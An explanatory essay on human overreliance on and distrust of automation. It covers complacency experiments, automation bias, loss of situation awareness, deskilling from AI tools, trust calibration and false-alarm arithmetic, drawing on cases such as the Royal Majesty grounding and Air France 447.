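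The automation had no information about whether anyone was checking it. The autopilot would have received the same input whether an officer compared the GPS with Loran-C every hour or never did. The receiver's alarm stopped after a second whether or not anyone had heard it. The NTSB recommended alarms that continue until a person silences them, which would at least provide the machine with a signal that someone was there to hear them.

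### Steady automation and divided attention

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), published two years before the grounding, reports the classic experiment on complacency. Forty people worked through four 30-minute sessions of a simulated flight. As in Parasuraman's 1996 experiment, they had two manual tasks while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed.

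For some participants, the automation detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant automation were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose automation varied. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied.

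The participants could therefore see the failures when they had nothing else to do. When they had two other tasks to perform, those whose automation behaved consistently seem to have given it less attention. This may have been complacency or a sensible way to divide limited attention. The number of failures they missed is not enough to tell which.

### When a check is worth its cost

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that calling operators complacent blames them for failing to detect signals, when the behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). An operator with several tasks cannot watch all of them all the time. Even the best schedule of checks leaves gaps in which a fault can occur, so a missed fault does not prove that the operator checked too little.

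A simple sum shows how much depends on the fault rate. Suppose a check costs 1, in time taken from other work, and a missed fault costs 500. If a check always finds a fault that is present, then:

Expected loss from not checking = fault rate × 500

| Fault rate | Expected loss from not checking | Cost of checking | Is a check worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 in 500 | 1 | 1 | It makes no difference |
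| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 1 | No |

If a fault occurs once in 1,000 occasions and each check uses one unit of resources, an operator who checked every time would use 1,000 units to avoid an average loss of 500. Never checking would be the better choice, even though the operator would eventually miss a fault and an investigator would probably then call him complacent.

Display design affects both how much effort a check takes and how many faults it finds. If a clearer display cuts the effort to a quarter, checking is worthwhile at any fault rate above 1 in 2,000. If the display is so poor that a check finds only half the faults, and the effort stays at its original level, checking is worthwhile only above 1 in 250. The same operator could therefore be checking too little with one display and enough with another.

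*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied this kind of reasoning to data from earlier research. It scored how participants divided their attention in a simulated flight and compared the results with the best possible strategy. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so. The paper therefore concludes that the data do not fit an explanation based on complacency.

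By the same calculation, the officers of the Royal Majesty monitored their GPS too little. Their ship had been in service for about three years, or 26,000 hours. If the GPS failed in this way once in that time, at a cost of $7 million, an hourly check was worth up to about $270. A glance at the Loran-C display would have cost far less. The drift took more than a day to become dangerous, so one comparison in each four-hour watch would probably have been enough. A failure rate based on a single accident is very rough, but the hourly check would still have been worthwhile if the true rate were a tenth as high.

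The officers, however, expected a GPS failure to make the map jump or set off the alarm. When neither happened, the chance of a fault must have seemed close to zero, so comparing the GPS with Loran-C would have seemed a waste of time. Their mistake about the alarm explains the lack of checking at least as well as laziness does.

To show overreliance, an experiment has to record how often people checked the automation, as well as how many faults they missed. It also has to establish how often they should have checked, which depends on how often faults occur, how much effort checking takes, and how much harm a missed fault does. Comparing these people with a group that works without the automation shows whether they would have caught the same faults unaided. To separate weak from strong automation bias, researchers must know what evidence each person saw before deciding.

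### Missed events and wrong directives

The experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999 included a group without automation. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the research. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response.

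Across 100 events, the aid was right about 88, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong directive for another six. The students knew that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Whenever the aid and the gauges disagreed, the students should have followed the gauges.

| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
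| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong directive | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Only one of them followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The figure of about six for wrong directives in the group without the aid comes from subtracting the other results from the total.

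Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) cited the difference between the groups as a reason for concern about modern cockpits. Yet the students with the aid did better overall, giving about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the events the aid got wrong. The aid is worth having if every event matters equally, but it does more harm than good if the events it gets wrong matter more than about 1.8 times as much as the others. In a cockpit they might well matter that much, because unusual events are often harder for automation to handle and more dangerous.

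On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. But those who agreed that it let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map made more errors, both omissions (correlation 0.44) and errors on wrong directives (0.66). The students answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had done rather than a belief that caused it. Still, an operator can estimate a machine's accuracy correctly, or even underestimate it, and be wrong about which tasks he is still responsible for.

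### Did they look?

A student who followed a wrong directive may never have checked the gauge, or may have checked it and believed the aid instead. To find out which was more likely, Skitka gave other students written scenarios that included both the aid's advice and the gauge readings. In one, the students supervised a nuclear power station. The computer recommended an emergency shutdown while the gauges showed nothing wrong, or the other way round. The students knew how reliable each source was.

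The preference for automation disappeared in these conditions. The 61 students in the nuclear scenario averaged 0.04 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). Skitka concluded that people in the flight experiment had mostly failed to look, which is the weak form of automation bias.

The scenarios also suggested that people may follow a bad directive because obeying it seems the safer mistake. Students tended to side with whichever source recommended a shutdown, especially if a real fault could release radioactivity. The average was 0.36 when the computer recommended it and −0.38 when the gauges did, with positive values favoring the computer. Obeying a false alarm may therefore be a poor measure of how much a person trusts the machine.

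Research on medical software also suggests that people often fail to look. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs with a simulated system. In simple cases, wrong advice increased omission errors by 33.3 percent and commission errors by 65.8 percent compared with no advice. One reason given for the commission errors was that students consulted less of the information that could have shown that the advice was wrong.

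But written scenarios leave out an uncertainty that matters in practice. The students had exact percentages for the reliability of each source, whereas professionals usually have to weigh the machine's answer against a judgement of their own that they are unsure about.

### When experts give up a correct answer

Rosbach and colleagues (2025) tested this with 28 pathology experts, as Jovchevski and colleagues report. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, first alone and then with an AI system's recommendation. The researchers could compare the two estimates to see when the AI's advice changed an expert's answer.

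The experts made 560 estimates with the AI's help. In 67 of them, they adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. This improved the result 29 times, but in the other 38 cases, about 7 percent of all the estimates, they replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one. Unless the AI was wrong every time, the share of its wrong recommendations that they accepted must have been higher.

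These experts had formed their own view before they saw the advice, so they cannot have erred by failing to look for themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues count these errors as strong automation bias. They also discuss a good objection, that the experiment did not control for the experts' confidence. An expert who is unsure of his estimate and has found the AI reliable may be right to defer to it, even though he will sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

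They reply that trust is too high if it exceeds what the system's performance warrants, however unsure the person feels. They imagine a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant creditworthy despite an irregular income. An AI system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data include too few people with such incomes, but he defers to it because it has usually been right. His general experience with the system is a poor reason to trust it in a case where he knows it is weak.

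The example is convincing because the officer has a specific reason for doubt. It is harder to tell whether the pathologists had one. If deferring to the AI was a bad policy, it should have made their results worse overall, but 38 harmful changes against 29 helpful ones is weak evidence that it did. If help and harm were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in three. The experiment shows clearly that AI advice can lead experts to abandon correct answers, but it shows less clearly that they would have done better to ignore the advice.

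An economic game experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in 2024 provides stronger evidence that people give AI advice too much weight. Participants looked at another player's record and judged whether that player would cooperate. Some then received advice labelled as coming from an AI or an expert. Among those who had judged cooperation very unlikely, 6 percent cooperated without advice, compared with 44 percent of those who received AI-labelled advice to cooperate. The same kind of advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect, so the label mattered as well as the content. However, the participants were playing a game with strangers and had no professional knowledge to defend.

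Professional experience only partly protects people from overreliance on automation. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong AI recommendations made radiologists of all experience levels less accurate at reading mammograms. The least experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the wrong recommendations. In an earlier study, however, experienced pilots were more likely to make errors of omission.

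Today's AI assistants can make contrary evidence harder to find. When an assistant builds an answer on assumptions, as in Laban's tests, a guess can look the same on the screen as a well-founded statement. The officers looking at the ship's map faced a similar problem. The pathologists could compare the AI's estimate with their own, but someone who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar subject often has no estimate to compare.

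### Attempts to reduce overreliance

In a follow-up experiment, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students, who flew either alone or in pairs. Some learned only that they could verify the aid's directives, while others learned that they had to. A third group also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to prevent them. For half of the crews, the aid added the word "Verify" to every directive.

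Only the lesson about the errors made crews less likely to follow wrong directives. Crews that received it followed an average of 2.59 of six, compared with 3.84 for crews with the ordinary instructions. Crews ordered to verify followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Neither the displayed reminder nor a second crew member helped. None of the measures reduced errors of omission. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same contrast between the two kinds of error in the published version.

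A likely reason is that seeing a wrong directive can remind a trained person to check it, but nothing appears when the aid misses an event. Within minutes of the lesson, the trained crews still followed more than two in five wrong directives, and the experiment did not test whether the benefit lasted. The second crew member might have helped more in a real cockpit, since the students playing co-pilot also had to solve 75 multiplication problems.

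Experiencing automation failures may help operators catch silent ones, those that trigger no alarm. In the 1993 experiment, people whose automation regularly became less reliable for a while remained better at catching its failures. A simulator could give operators this experience, including with silent failures, without making a working autopilot unreliable. The experiment supports such training only indirectly, because its participants encountered failures during the task itself, not in earlier training.

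Explaining automation's weaknesses can backfire. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants learned that an aid had made twice as many errors as they had. Explaining why the aid might make errors increased their trust in it. Knowing the reason for an error can make it seem exceptional or forgivable. Explaining a particular recommendation might have a different effect if the explanation includes something the user can check.

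Another idea is to slow people down. Jovchevski and colleagues favour two tools, "reflection machines" and "defeaters", that add friction to the use of automated advice so that people think about it more critically. They make a philosophical case for these tools and do not test them. In Rosbach's experiment, time pressure did not make the pathologists accept wrong advice more often, but it made their errors considerably larger when they did. A compulsory delay might therefore reduce the size of errors more than their number. It could also have no effect, because people may not use the extra time to think about the advice.

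Designers can also change what the machine shows. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, automation bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis. It also tends to be stronger when users aren't told how certain the aid's output is in each case. On the Royal Majesty, a large "position estimated" label across the map would have shown this uncertainty where the officers were looking.

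Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the word "over-reliance" can direct attention to the wrong remedy. It implies that the user is at fault, so organisations respond with training or new procedures, which address only some of the causes. After the Royal Majesty ran aground, the NTSB recommended better watchkeeping, but it also wanted the autopilot to compare positions from independent receivers and alert the crew when they disagreed. It thought this might have prevented the accident. A machine can easily make this comparison every second, so it is worthwhile even when faults are very rare. But the two sources must be independent. The ship already had an alarm that compared two positions, and its silence helped to convince the officers that they were on course.

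## Loss of situation awareness

The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. The Royal Majesty's officers failed at all three. None of them saw the letters on the GPS screen. The second officer heard about the red lights but did not work out that they meant the ship was far to the west. Nobody foresaw that the ship's course led onto a shoal.

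Overreliance is a behavior that can reduce situation awareness, the operator's knowledge of what is happening. The officers lost awareness partly because they checked too little, but an operator can check diligently and still not understand. The flight engineer in Norman's fuel-leak case noticed the odd gauge reading, but checking the gauge more often would not have helped him understand it.

### Stopping the simulation to ask

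Endsley's best-known way to measure awareness is to freeze a simulation at a moment the operator can't predict. The screens go blank, and the operator answers questions. An air traffic controller might have to say how high an aircraft is flying, whether it is following its instructions, and which two aircraft will come too close if nobody acts. Each question tests one of the levels. The researcher then compares the answers with the simulator's record.

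The method interrupts the work, and because the screens are blank during the questions, it partly tests memory. A controller who cannot recall an altitude but knows where to find it may be working well. Some researchers therefore leave the displays on and measure how long people take to answer.

Asking operators to rate their own awareness is easier, but people often don't know what they have missed. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a study at Macquarie University in Australia. Drivers using automation overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond, and they recognised hazards more slowly than people driving themselves.

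### How automation takes awareness away

Operators are "out of the loop" when automation controls the process and they have lost track of it. The National Academies committee gives three reasons: people monitor poorly, get too little feedback from the automation, and are less engaged in the task.

When people act less, they get less feedback, as in Norman's control loop. A driver steering by hand feels ice or a crosswind through the wheel, but loses that cue when the automation makes the corrections.

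People also seem to learn less about a process by watching it than by controlling it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch cites experiments by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automated one. One likely reason is that acting requires predicting the result. A driver who presses the brake expects the car to slow by a certain amount and notices if it doesn't, while a passenger doesn't need to form that expectation.

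An operator can lose situation awareness in a minute and regain it almost as fast. Skills fade over a longer period, and the operator needs practice to recover them. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned that automation could turn an experienced operator into an inexperienced one.

Some flying skills fade more than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots need these skills to maintain situation awareness, so a check of how smoothly they fly by hand could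 miss the more serious loss. However, the study was small, and without measurements from earlier in the pilots' careers it could not show how much skill each had lost.

### Handing back control

The machine contributes to the problem when it returns control. A car usually asks its driver to take over because it has reached one of its own limits, such as being unable to detect lane markings. It has no record of what the driver has missed, so it makes the same request to a driver who has been watching a lorry drift towards him as to one who has not noticed the lorry.

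The crash of Air France 447 on 1 June 2009 shows how little information a crew may get in such a handover. Ice crystals blocked the Airbus A330's speed probes over the Atlantic at night, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. According to the BEA, the computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but no cockpit display clearly showed this to the crew. The stall warning also stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computers to accept as valid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning came back.

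A better operator model could make handovers more informative. A car with a camera that tracks the driver's eyes could compare where he has looked with the objects its sensors have detected, and point out a motorcycle he has not looked at. This would help mainly with perception, because the camera could not show whether a driver who had looked at the motorcycle understood that it was about to cross his path.

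### Recovery after an expert system fails

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested whether lost awareness slows people down when automation fails. Participants chose routes in a simulated car journey with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make decisions. The five levels of control ranged from deciding alone to watching the system decide everything. Then the system failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

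People who had been using the automation took longer to make decisions after it failed, and people with low awareness tended to decide slowly. Those who had kept some control lost less awareness than those who had only watched. A later analysis coded the results as −0.84 for both awareness and recovery, on a scale where −1 means that each increase in automation makes the outcome worse.

The participants understood the situation less well than people working by hand, but they perceived its basic facts about as well. This suggests that they had not simply stopped looking. Competing tasks might explain the missed failures in the 1993 complacency experiment, but they cannot explain the loss of understanding here, because these participants had only one task.

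Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. But people who have not made a decision for a while may also be slow because they are out of practice, even if they understand the situation. Giving some participants a full briefing just before the failure would help separate the two explanations. If those participants were still slow, lack of awareness could not be the whole reason.

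In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber compared the effects of automating different parts of a task. People performed better when the computer carried out the chosen actions, but only while it worked. After a failure, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse. Awareness was higher when the computer chose between options, so more automation does not always mean less awareness, perhaps because it can free attention for the rest of the situation.

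### The trade-off across 18 experiments

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage or took over a later stage. In a hospital, for example, a machine might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, diagnose the illness, recommend a treatment, or give the drug through an automatic pump.

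Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment, counting only statistically significant differences. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. Without ties, it is:

Tau = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

If performance after a failure gets worse at every step from low to medium to high automation, all three pairs are in opposite orders and tau is −1. If two pairs agree and one does not, tau is +0.33. The averages across experiments were:

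| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau | As automation increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | It improved. |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 | It got worse. |
| Workload, as rated by operators | 12 | −0.24 | It tended to fall. |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | It fell. |

Wickens calls this trade-off the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. The evidence is stronger for the benefit than for the harm. The result for awareness only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), on a test for an effect in one direction. Tau measures the consistency of a ranking, so −0.34 does not mean that performance fell by 34 percent, and it does not show whether operators were two seconds or two minutes slower.

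The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose or carried out an action. Tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This would make sense if people maintain their awareness by choosing what to do. But only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure, and both came from the same laboratory in Berlin, so other laboratories need to confirm the −0.90.

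Based on this research, the National Academies committee nevertheless expects AI that gathers and combines information to harm situation awareness least, and AI that performs an entire function to harm it most. It also warns that keeping people partly involved usually does not fully solve the problem.

### Control rooms that did not show the trade-off

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, mostly on simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that such results may not apply to professionals in complex workplaces. Three of the experiments with non-students measured situation awareness, and none of them found a significant effect on it.

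However, those three results are weak evidence of no effect. One experiment had six participants, and another had three for each degree of automation. With so few people, even a substantial effect can fail to reach significance, and the ranking method then records it as zero. Two of the three experiments also used military personnel who were not experts in the task.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) reanalyses and reinterprets four studies led by other researchers in nuclear control-room simulators. In a study from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with its failures. The researchers searched the data for signs that crews had fallen out of the loop, and process experts then examined 17 probable cases, but performance had not declined as expected. For an experiment from 1998, Jamieson and Skraaning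 could not establish how automated each scenario was, because different ways of counting the activity of the plant's automatic devices could justify almost any ranking.

The other two studies varied how much of a written procedure a computer carried out. In one, mostly with engineers working alone, more automation made routine work more efficient but had no significant effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. In the other, eight crews of licensed operators each worked at all four degrees of automation. A relief valve stuck open during a test, and later plant disturbances made the stuck valve matter again. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports this second experiment in full.

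| Measure | Result as automation increased | Does it fit the trade-off? |
|---|---|---|
| Handling of the failed valve | No significant change | No |
| Workload | No significant change | No |
| Awareness, measured by questionnaire | It improved. | No, it points the other way. |
| Operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems | They reported more difficulty. | Yes |

The improvement in awareness is less clear than it first seems. Jamieson and Skraaning report a large effect size of 0.30, where 1 would mean that automation explained all the relevant variation, but this figure comes from a test for a steady upward trend. The ordinary test for any difference between the four conditions was borderline (p = 0.05), and the usual formula converts that result to an effect size of about 0.11.

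Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues object in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment did not test their claim, because the valve failed but the computerised procedure system kept working. Automation that helps operators manage a fault may well be useful while it works, but the trade-off they claim concerns what happens when the automation stops or gives wrong advice.

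This is a strong reason not to treat the result as a refutation. It also limits what the trade-off can predict about real accidents, because automation often keeps working when something else in the plant or aircraft has broken. The China Airlines 747 lost engine power while its autopilot worked normally, and the crew still lost track of what was happening.

The awareness questionnaire is another weak point. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. As Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The ratings may also miss confusion that a crew had resolved by the end of the scenario.

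Wickens and colleagues also thought that eight crews might be too few to detect a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning later added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). The added data make a large effect on the handling of such faults less likely, but they still don't cover a failure of the procedure system itself.

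Differences between the settings could also matter. Nuclear operators know their plant far better than students know a task they learned that morning, and they work in crews whose members can correct one another. The crews also followed a procedure step by step, which may have kept them involved even when the computer did more of the work. A valve stuck open in every scenario, so after the first one the crews had reason to expect it.

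The operators' ratings of their own difficulty are hard to dismiss, but they could reflect either a real loss of awareness that the experts made up for with extra effort, or dislike of an unfamiliar system. A decisive experiment would let licensed crews get used to the system, then make it skip a step or recommend a wrong one, once and without warning. Freezing the simulator shortly before the error would let researchers check what the crews knew, although they would have to leave out the freeze in some runs in case it alerted the crews.

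### Does "loss of situation awareness" explain anything?

Accident reports often state that a crew lost situation awareness. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected that this only relabels the failure. The explanation is circular if a crew is said to have flown into a mountain because it lost situation awareness, and the only evidence of that loss is the crash. Dekker and Hollnagel called such ideas folk models, which replace one broad label with another instead of breaking it down into things that researchers can observe. They also argued that nobody can prove a folk model wrong, and that people apply it far beyond the situations it came from.

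Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*, that situation awareness is distinct from performance and that researchers can measure it against the facts. They argued that many experiments support the concept, that it makes falsifiable predictions, and that it helps identify which remedy an operator needs.

Loss of situation awareness is a circular explanation when an investigator infers it from the accident. The crew of Air France 447 did not understand their situation, but that explains little. The missing message about the airspeeds and the stall warning that came back at the wrong moment explain much more, and designers can change both.

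A frozen simulation avoids the circular reasoning because the researcher records what the operator knows before anything has gone wrong. Parasuraman and his colleagues are also right that awareness and performance can diverge. A working autopilot flies the aircraft well however little the crew knows. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. The association would probably be stronger if the two were the same thing, although imprecise measures would also weaken it. It does not show that awareness causes good performance, since skilled operators may do well on both.

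The 2014 meta-analysis counted certain mistakes as signs of lost awareness, such as following wrong advice or missing an event that the automation had not announced. An experiment that measures awareness this way cannot show that lost awareness *caused* the mistakes, and combining it with many others does not fix this. This weakens the average of −0.29 for awareness, but not the finding that people performed worse after failures.

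Whether the concept of situation awareness can be proved wrong depends on how researchers treat results that contradict it. The prediction that more automation reduces awareness is testable, and Jamieson and Skraaning reported the opposite. Wickens and colleagues had good reasons to reject their measure, but researchers who choose a measure only after seeing the results can defend almost any theory. Agreeing on the questions in advance would answer Dekker and Hollnagel better than running more experiments.

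Their complaint about stretching the concept too far also has some merit. A result from students choosing routes may not apply to a nuclear control room or to a programmer reviewing code. But that is a reason to test the concept in each setting rather than abandon it.

Measuring situation awareness can point to a remedy when researchers report its levels separately. In the route-planning experiment, people had perceived the facts but understood them less well, a difference that a single score for "situation awareness" would have hidden. Making the same facts larger or brighter would probably have done little, because people needed help to see what the facts meant for their route.

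### Fading and unformed skills among people who work with AI

Evidence of fading skill now also comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 examinations each.

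Before the doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. After they began using it, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI. This is a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The examination date determined whether a doctor used AI, so doctors could not have reserved it for difficult cases.

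The fall might still have had another cause, because the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The total number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than before they had it. Fading skill could explain this only if the loss outweighed the AI's help, while a heavier workload or a change in the patients could explain both declines.

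The doctors' detection rate may also have fallen without any loss of skill, because they had become used to waiting for the AI's highlights and searched less actively when there were none. If so, it should recover soon after the AI is withdrawn, whereas a lost skill would take longer to return.

For programmers, the best evidence concerns skills that never form. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 mostly junior software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, a fairly large difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. The assistant group had finished the learning task about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

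The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a person needs to supervise an AI that writes it. The engineers who worked without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them, which fits the idea that people learn from acting and seeing the result. Engineers who asked the assistant for explanations or used it to test their understanding scored much better than those who let it do the work. But they had chosen how to use it, so they may have been more motivated or capable from the start.

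The engineers took the quiz immediately after a single short session with a chat assistant, so the experiment does not show what happens over months of work or how people fare with today's agents, which can write and run whole programs with little help. People who supervise such agents may never encounter the errors the other group learned from, unless they deliberately do part of the work themselves.

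## Distrust and disuse of automation

Operators who turn down useful automation lose its benefits, although engineers who do part of the work themselves may keep their skills. Lee and See note in *Trust in automation* (2004) that some operators in the paper mills Zuboff studied rejected the new automated controllers. The controllers may have worked well, but the operators could no longer hear and smell the process to judge for themselves.

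### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four ways people deal with automation. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse happens when designers automate a function, or managers introduce automation, without enough regard for how it will affect people's performance, so that operators are left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do.

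Abuse of automation by designers or managers can cause operators to misuse or disuse it. For example, a hospital might install patient monitors without adjusting their alarm limits to the patients on each ward. If the alarms then sound constantly and a nurse learns to ignore them, she is disusing the monitors, but retraining her would not correct the limits.

### Trust that matches the machine

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, and it depends on more than trust. A pilot may trust the autopilot but still fly by hand because there is no time to program it.

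Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the automation's capability can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it can lead to disuse. Lee and See add two requirements, resolution and specificity. Trust has good resolution when it changes enough as capability changes. If a driver trusts a system that works half the time almost as much as one that works nearly always, that trust has poor resolution. Trust is specific when it attaches to a particular function at a particular time. For example, a driver might trust the car's steering on a dry motorway but not in snow, and trust its speed control in both.

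People can base their trust on the automation's performance, on how it works, or on what its designers meant it to do. Trust based on several of these tends to be more stable. An operator who knows only how the automation has performed in the past cannot tell whether an odd action is a fault or a sensible response to something the operator has not noticed.

### Apparent faults and unnecessary warnings

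In Sarter and Woods's survey, an aircraft descended steeply to rejoin the computer's planned path. The computer was following its rules, but a pilot who did not know them could easily have suspected a malfunction. According to research that Lee and See review, such automation surprises can reduce trust even when the automation performs well.

The predictability of an error can matter more to trust than its size. In experiments, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one. This is reasonable, because someone whose scale always reads two kilograms too high can subtract two, but he can't correct a scale that is wrong by a different amount each time. People also continue to rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand.

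Automation also causes distrust when it misjudges the operator. A driver sees the car ahead slow down and is already moving his foot to the brake when a collision warning sounds. The sensor has measured the gap correctly, but the warning is useless to him. Driver monitoring causes the same distrust when it warns an attentive driver to pay attention.

Jones explains in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that designers face a dilemma, because an earlier warning gives the driver more time to react but is more likely to be unnecessary. The sensor may be wrong, or the hazard may disappear by itself. Frequent unnecessary warnings reduce trust and make the system less effective. A car could withhold its warning when a camera shows that the driver is looking at the hazard, but it would then also fail to warn a driver who is looking at the hazard while daydreaming.

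### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very sensitive alarm can be wrong nearly every time it sounds if the danger is rare. Suppose an alarm detects 99 percent of dangerous cases, also sounds in 5 percent of safe ones, and danger is present in one case in 1,000. In 100,000 cases, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Danger** | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| **No danger** | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
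| **Total** | 5,094 | 94,906 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms are true, or about 2 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any set of rates. If *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the share of cases in which danger is present, then:

Share of alarms that are true = *hp* ÷ [*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change to the example | Share of alarms that are true |
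|---|---|
| None | 1.9% |
| The alarm detects every danger. | 2.0% |
| The false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 1%. | 9% |
| The false-alarm rate falls to 0.1%. | 50% |
| Danger is present in one case in 100. | 17% |

Detecting every real danger makes almost no difference to the proportion of alarms that are false, because nearly all the alarms come from the huge number of safe cases. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) applied this reasoning to cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. They found that even a sensitive warning system that rarely sounds in safe cases could produce mostly false alarms, because collisions are so rare.

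Designers usually accept this because they assume that missing a danger does more harm than a false alarm. In the example there are about 50 false alarms for every danger detected. If an accident does more than 50 times as much harm as an interruption, the alarm is worth having, provided the operator responds every time.

Frequent false alarms can lead operators to respond slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. If each alarm has a 2 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, an operator who has answered 50 alarms has a 36 percent chance of never having found a real danger.

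Silence from the same alarm is very informative, because danger is present in only about one silent case in 95,000. Researchers therefore distinguish compliance, responding when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which here means assuming that all is well when it is silent. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, and missed dangers mainly reduce reliance. An operator who barely reacts to the alarm but relaxes when it is silent understands its accuracy quite well. Barely reacting may still be a serious mistake, because a 2 percent chance of a crash is worth a quick check.

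An alarm that misses more dangers can therefore protect people better. Suppose designers raise the threshold so that the alarm detects 90 of 100 dangers instead of 99 and gives far fewer false alarms. The change will prevent more accidents if it raises the share of true alarms that operators act on by more than a tenth, for example from 50 to 56 percent.

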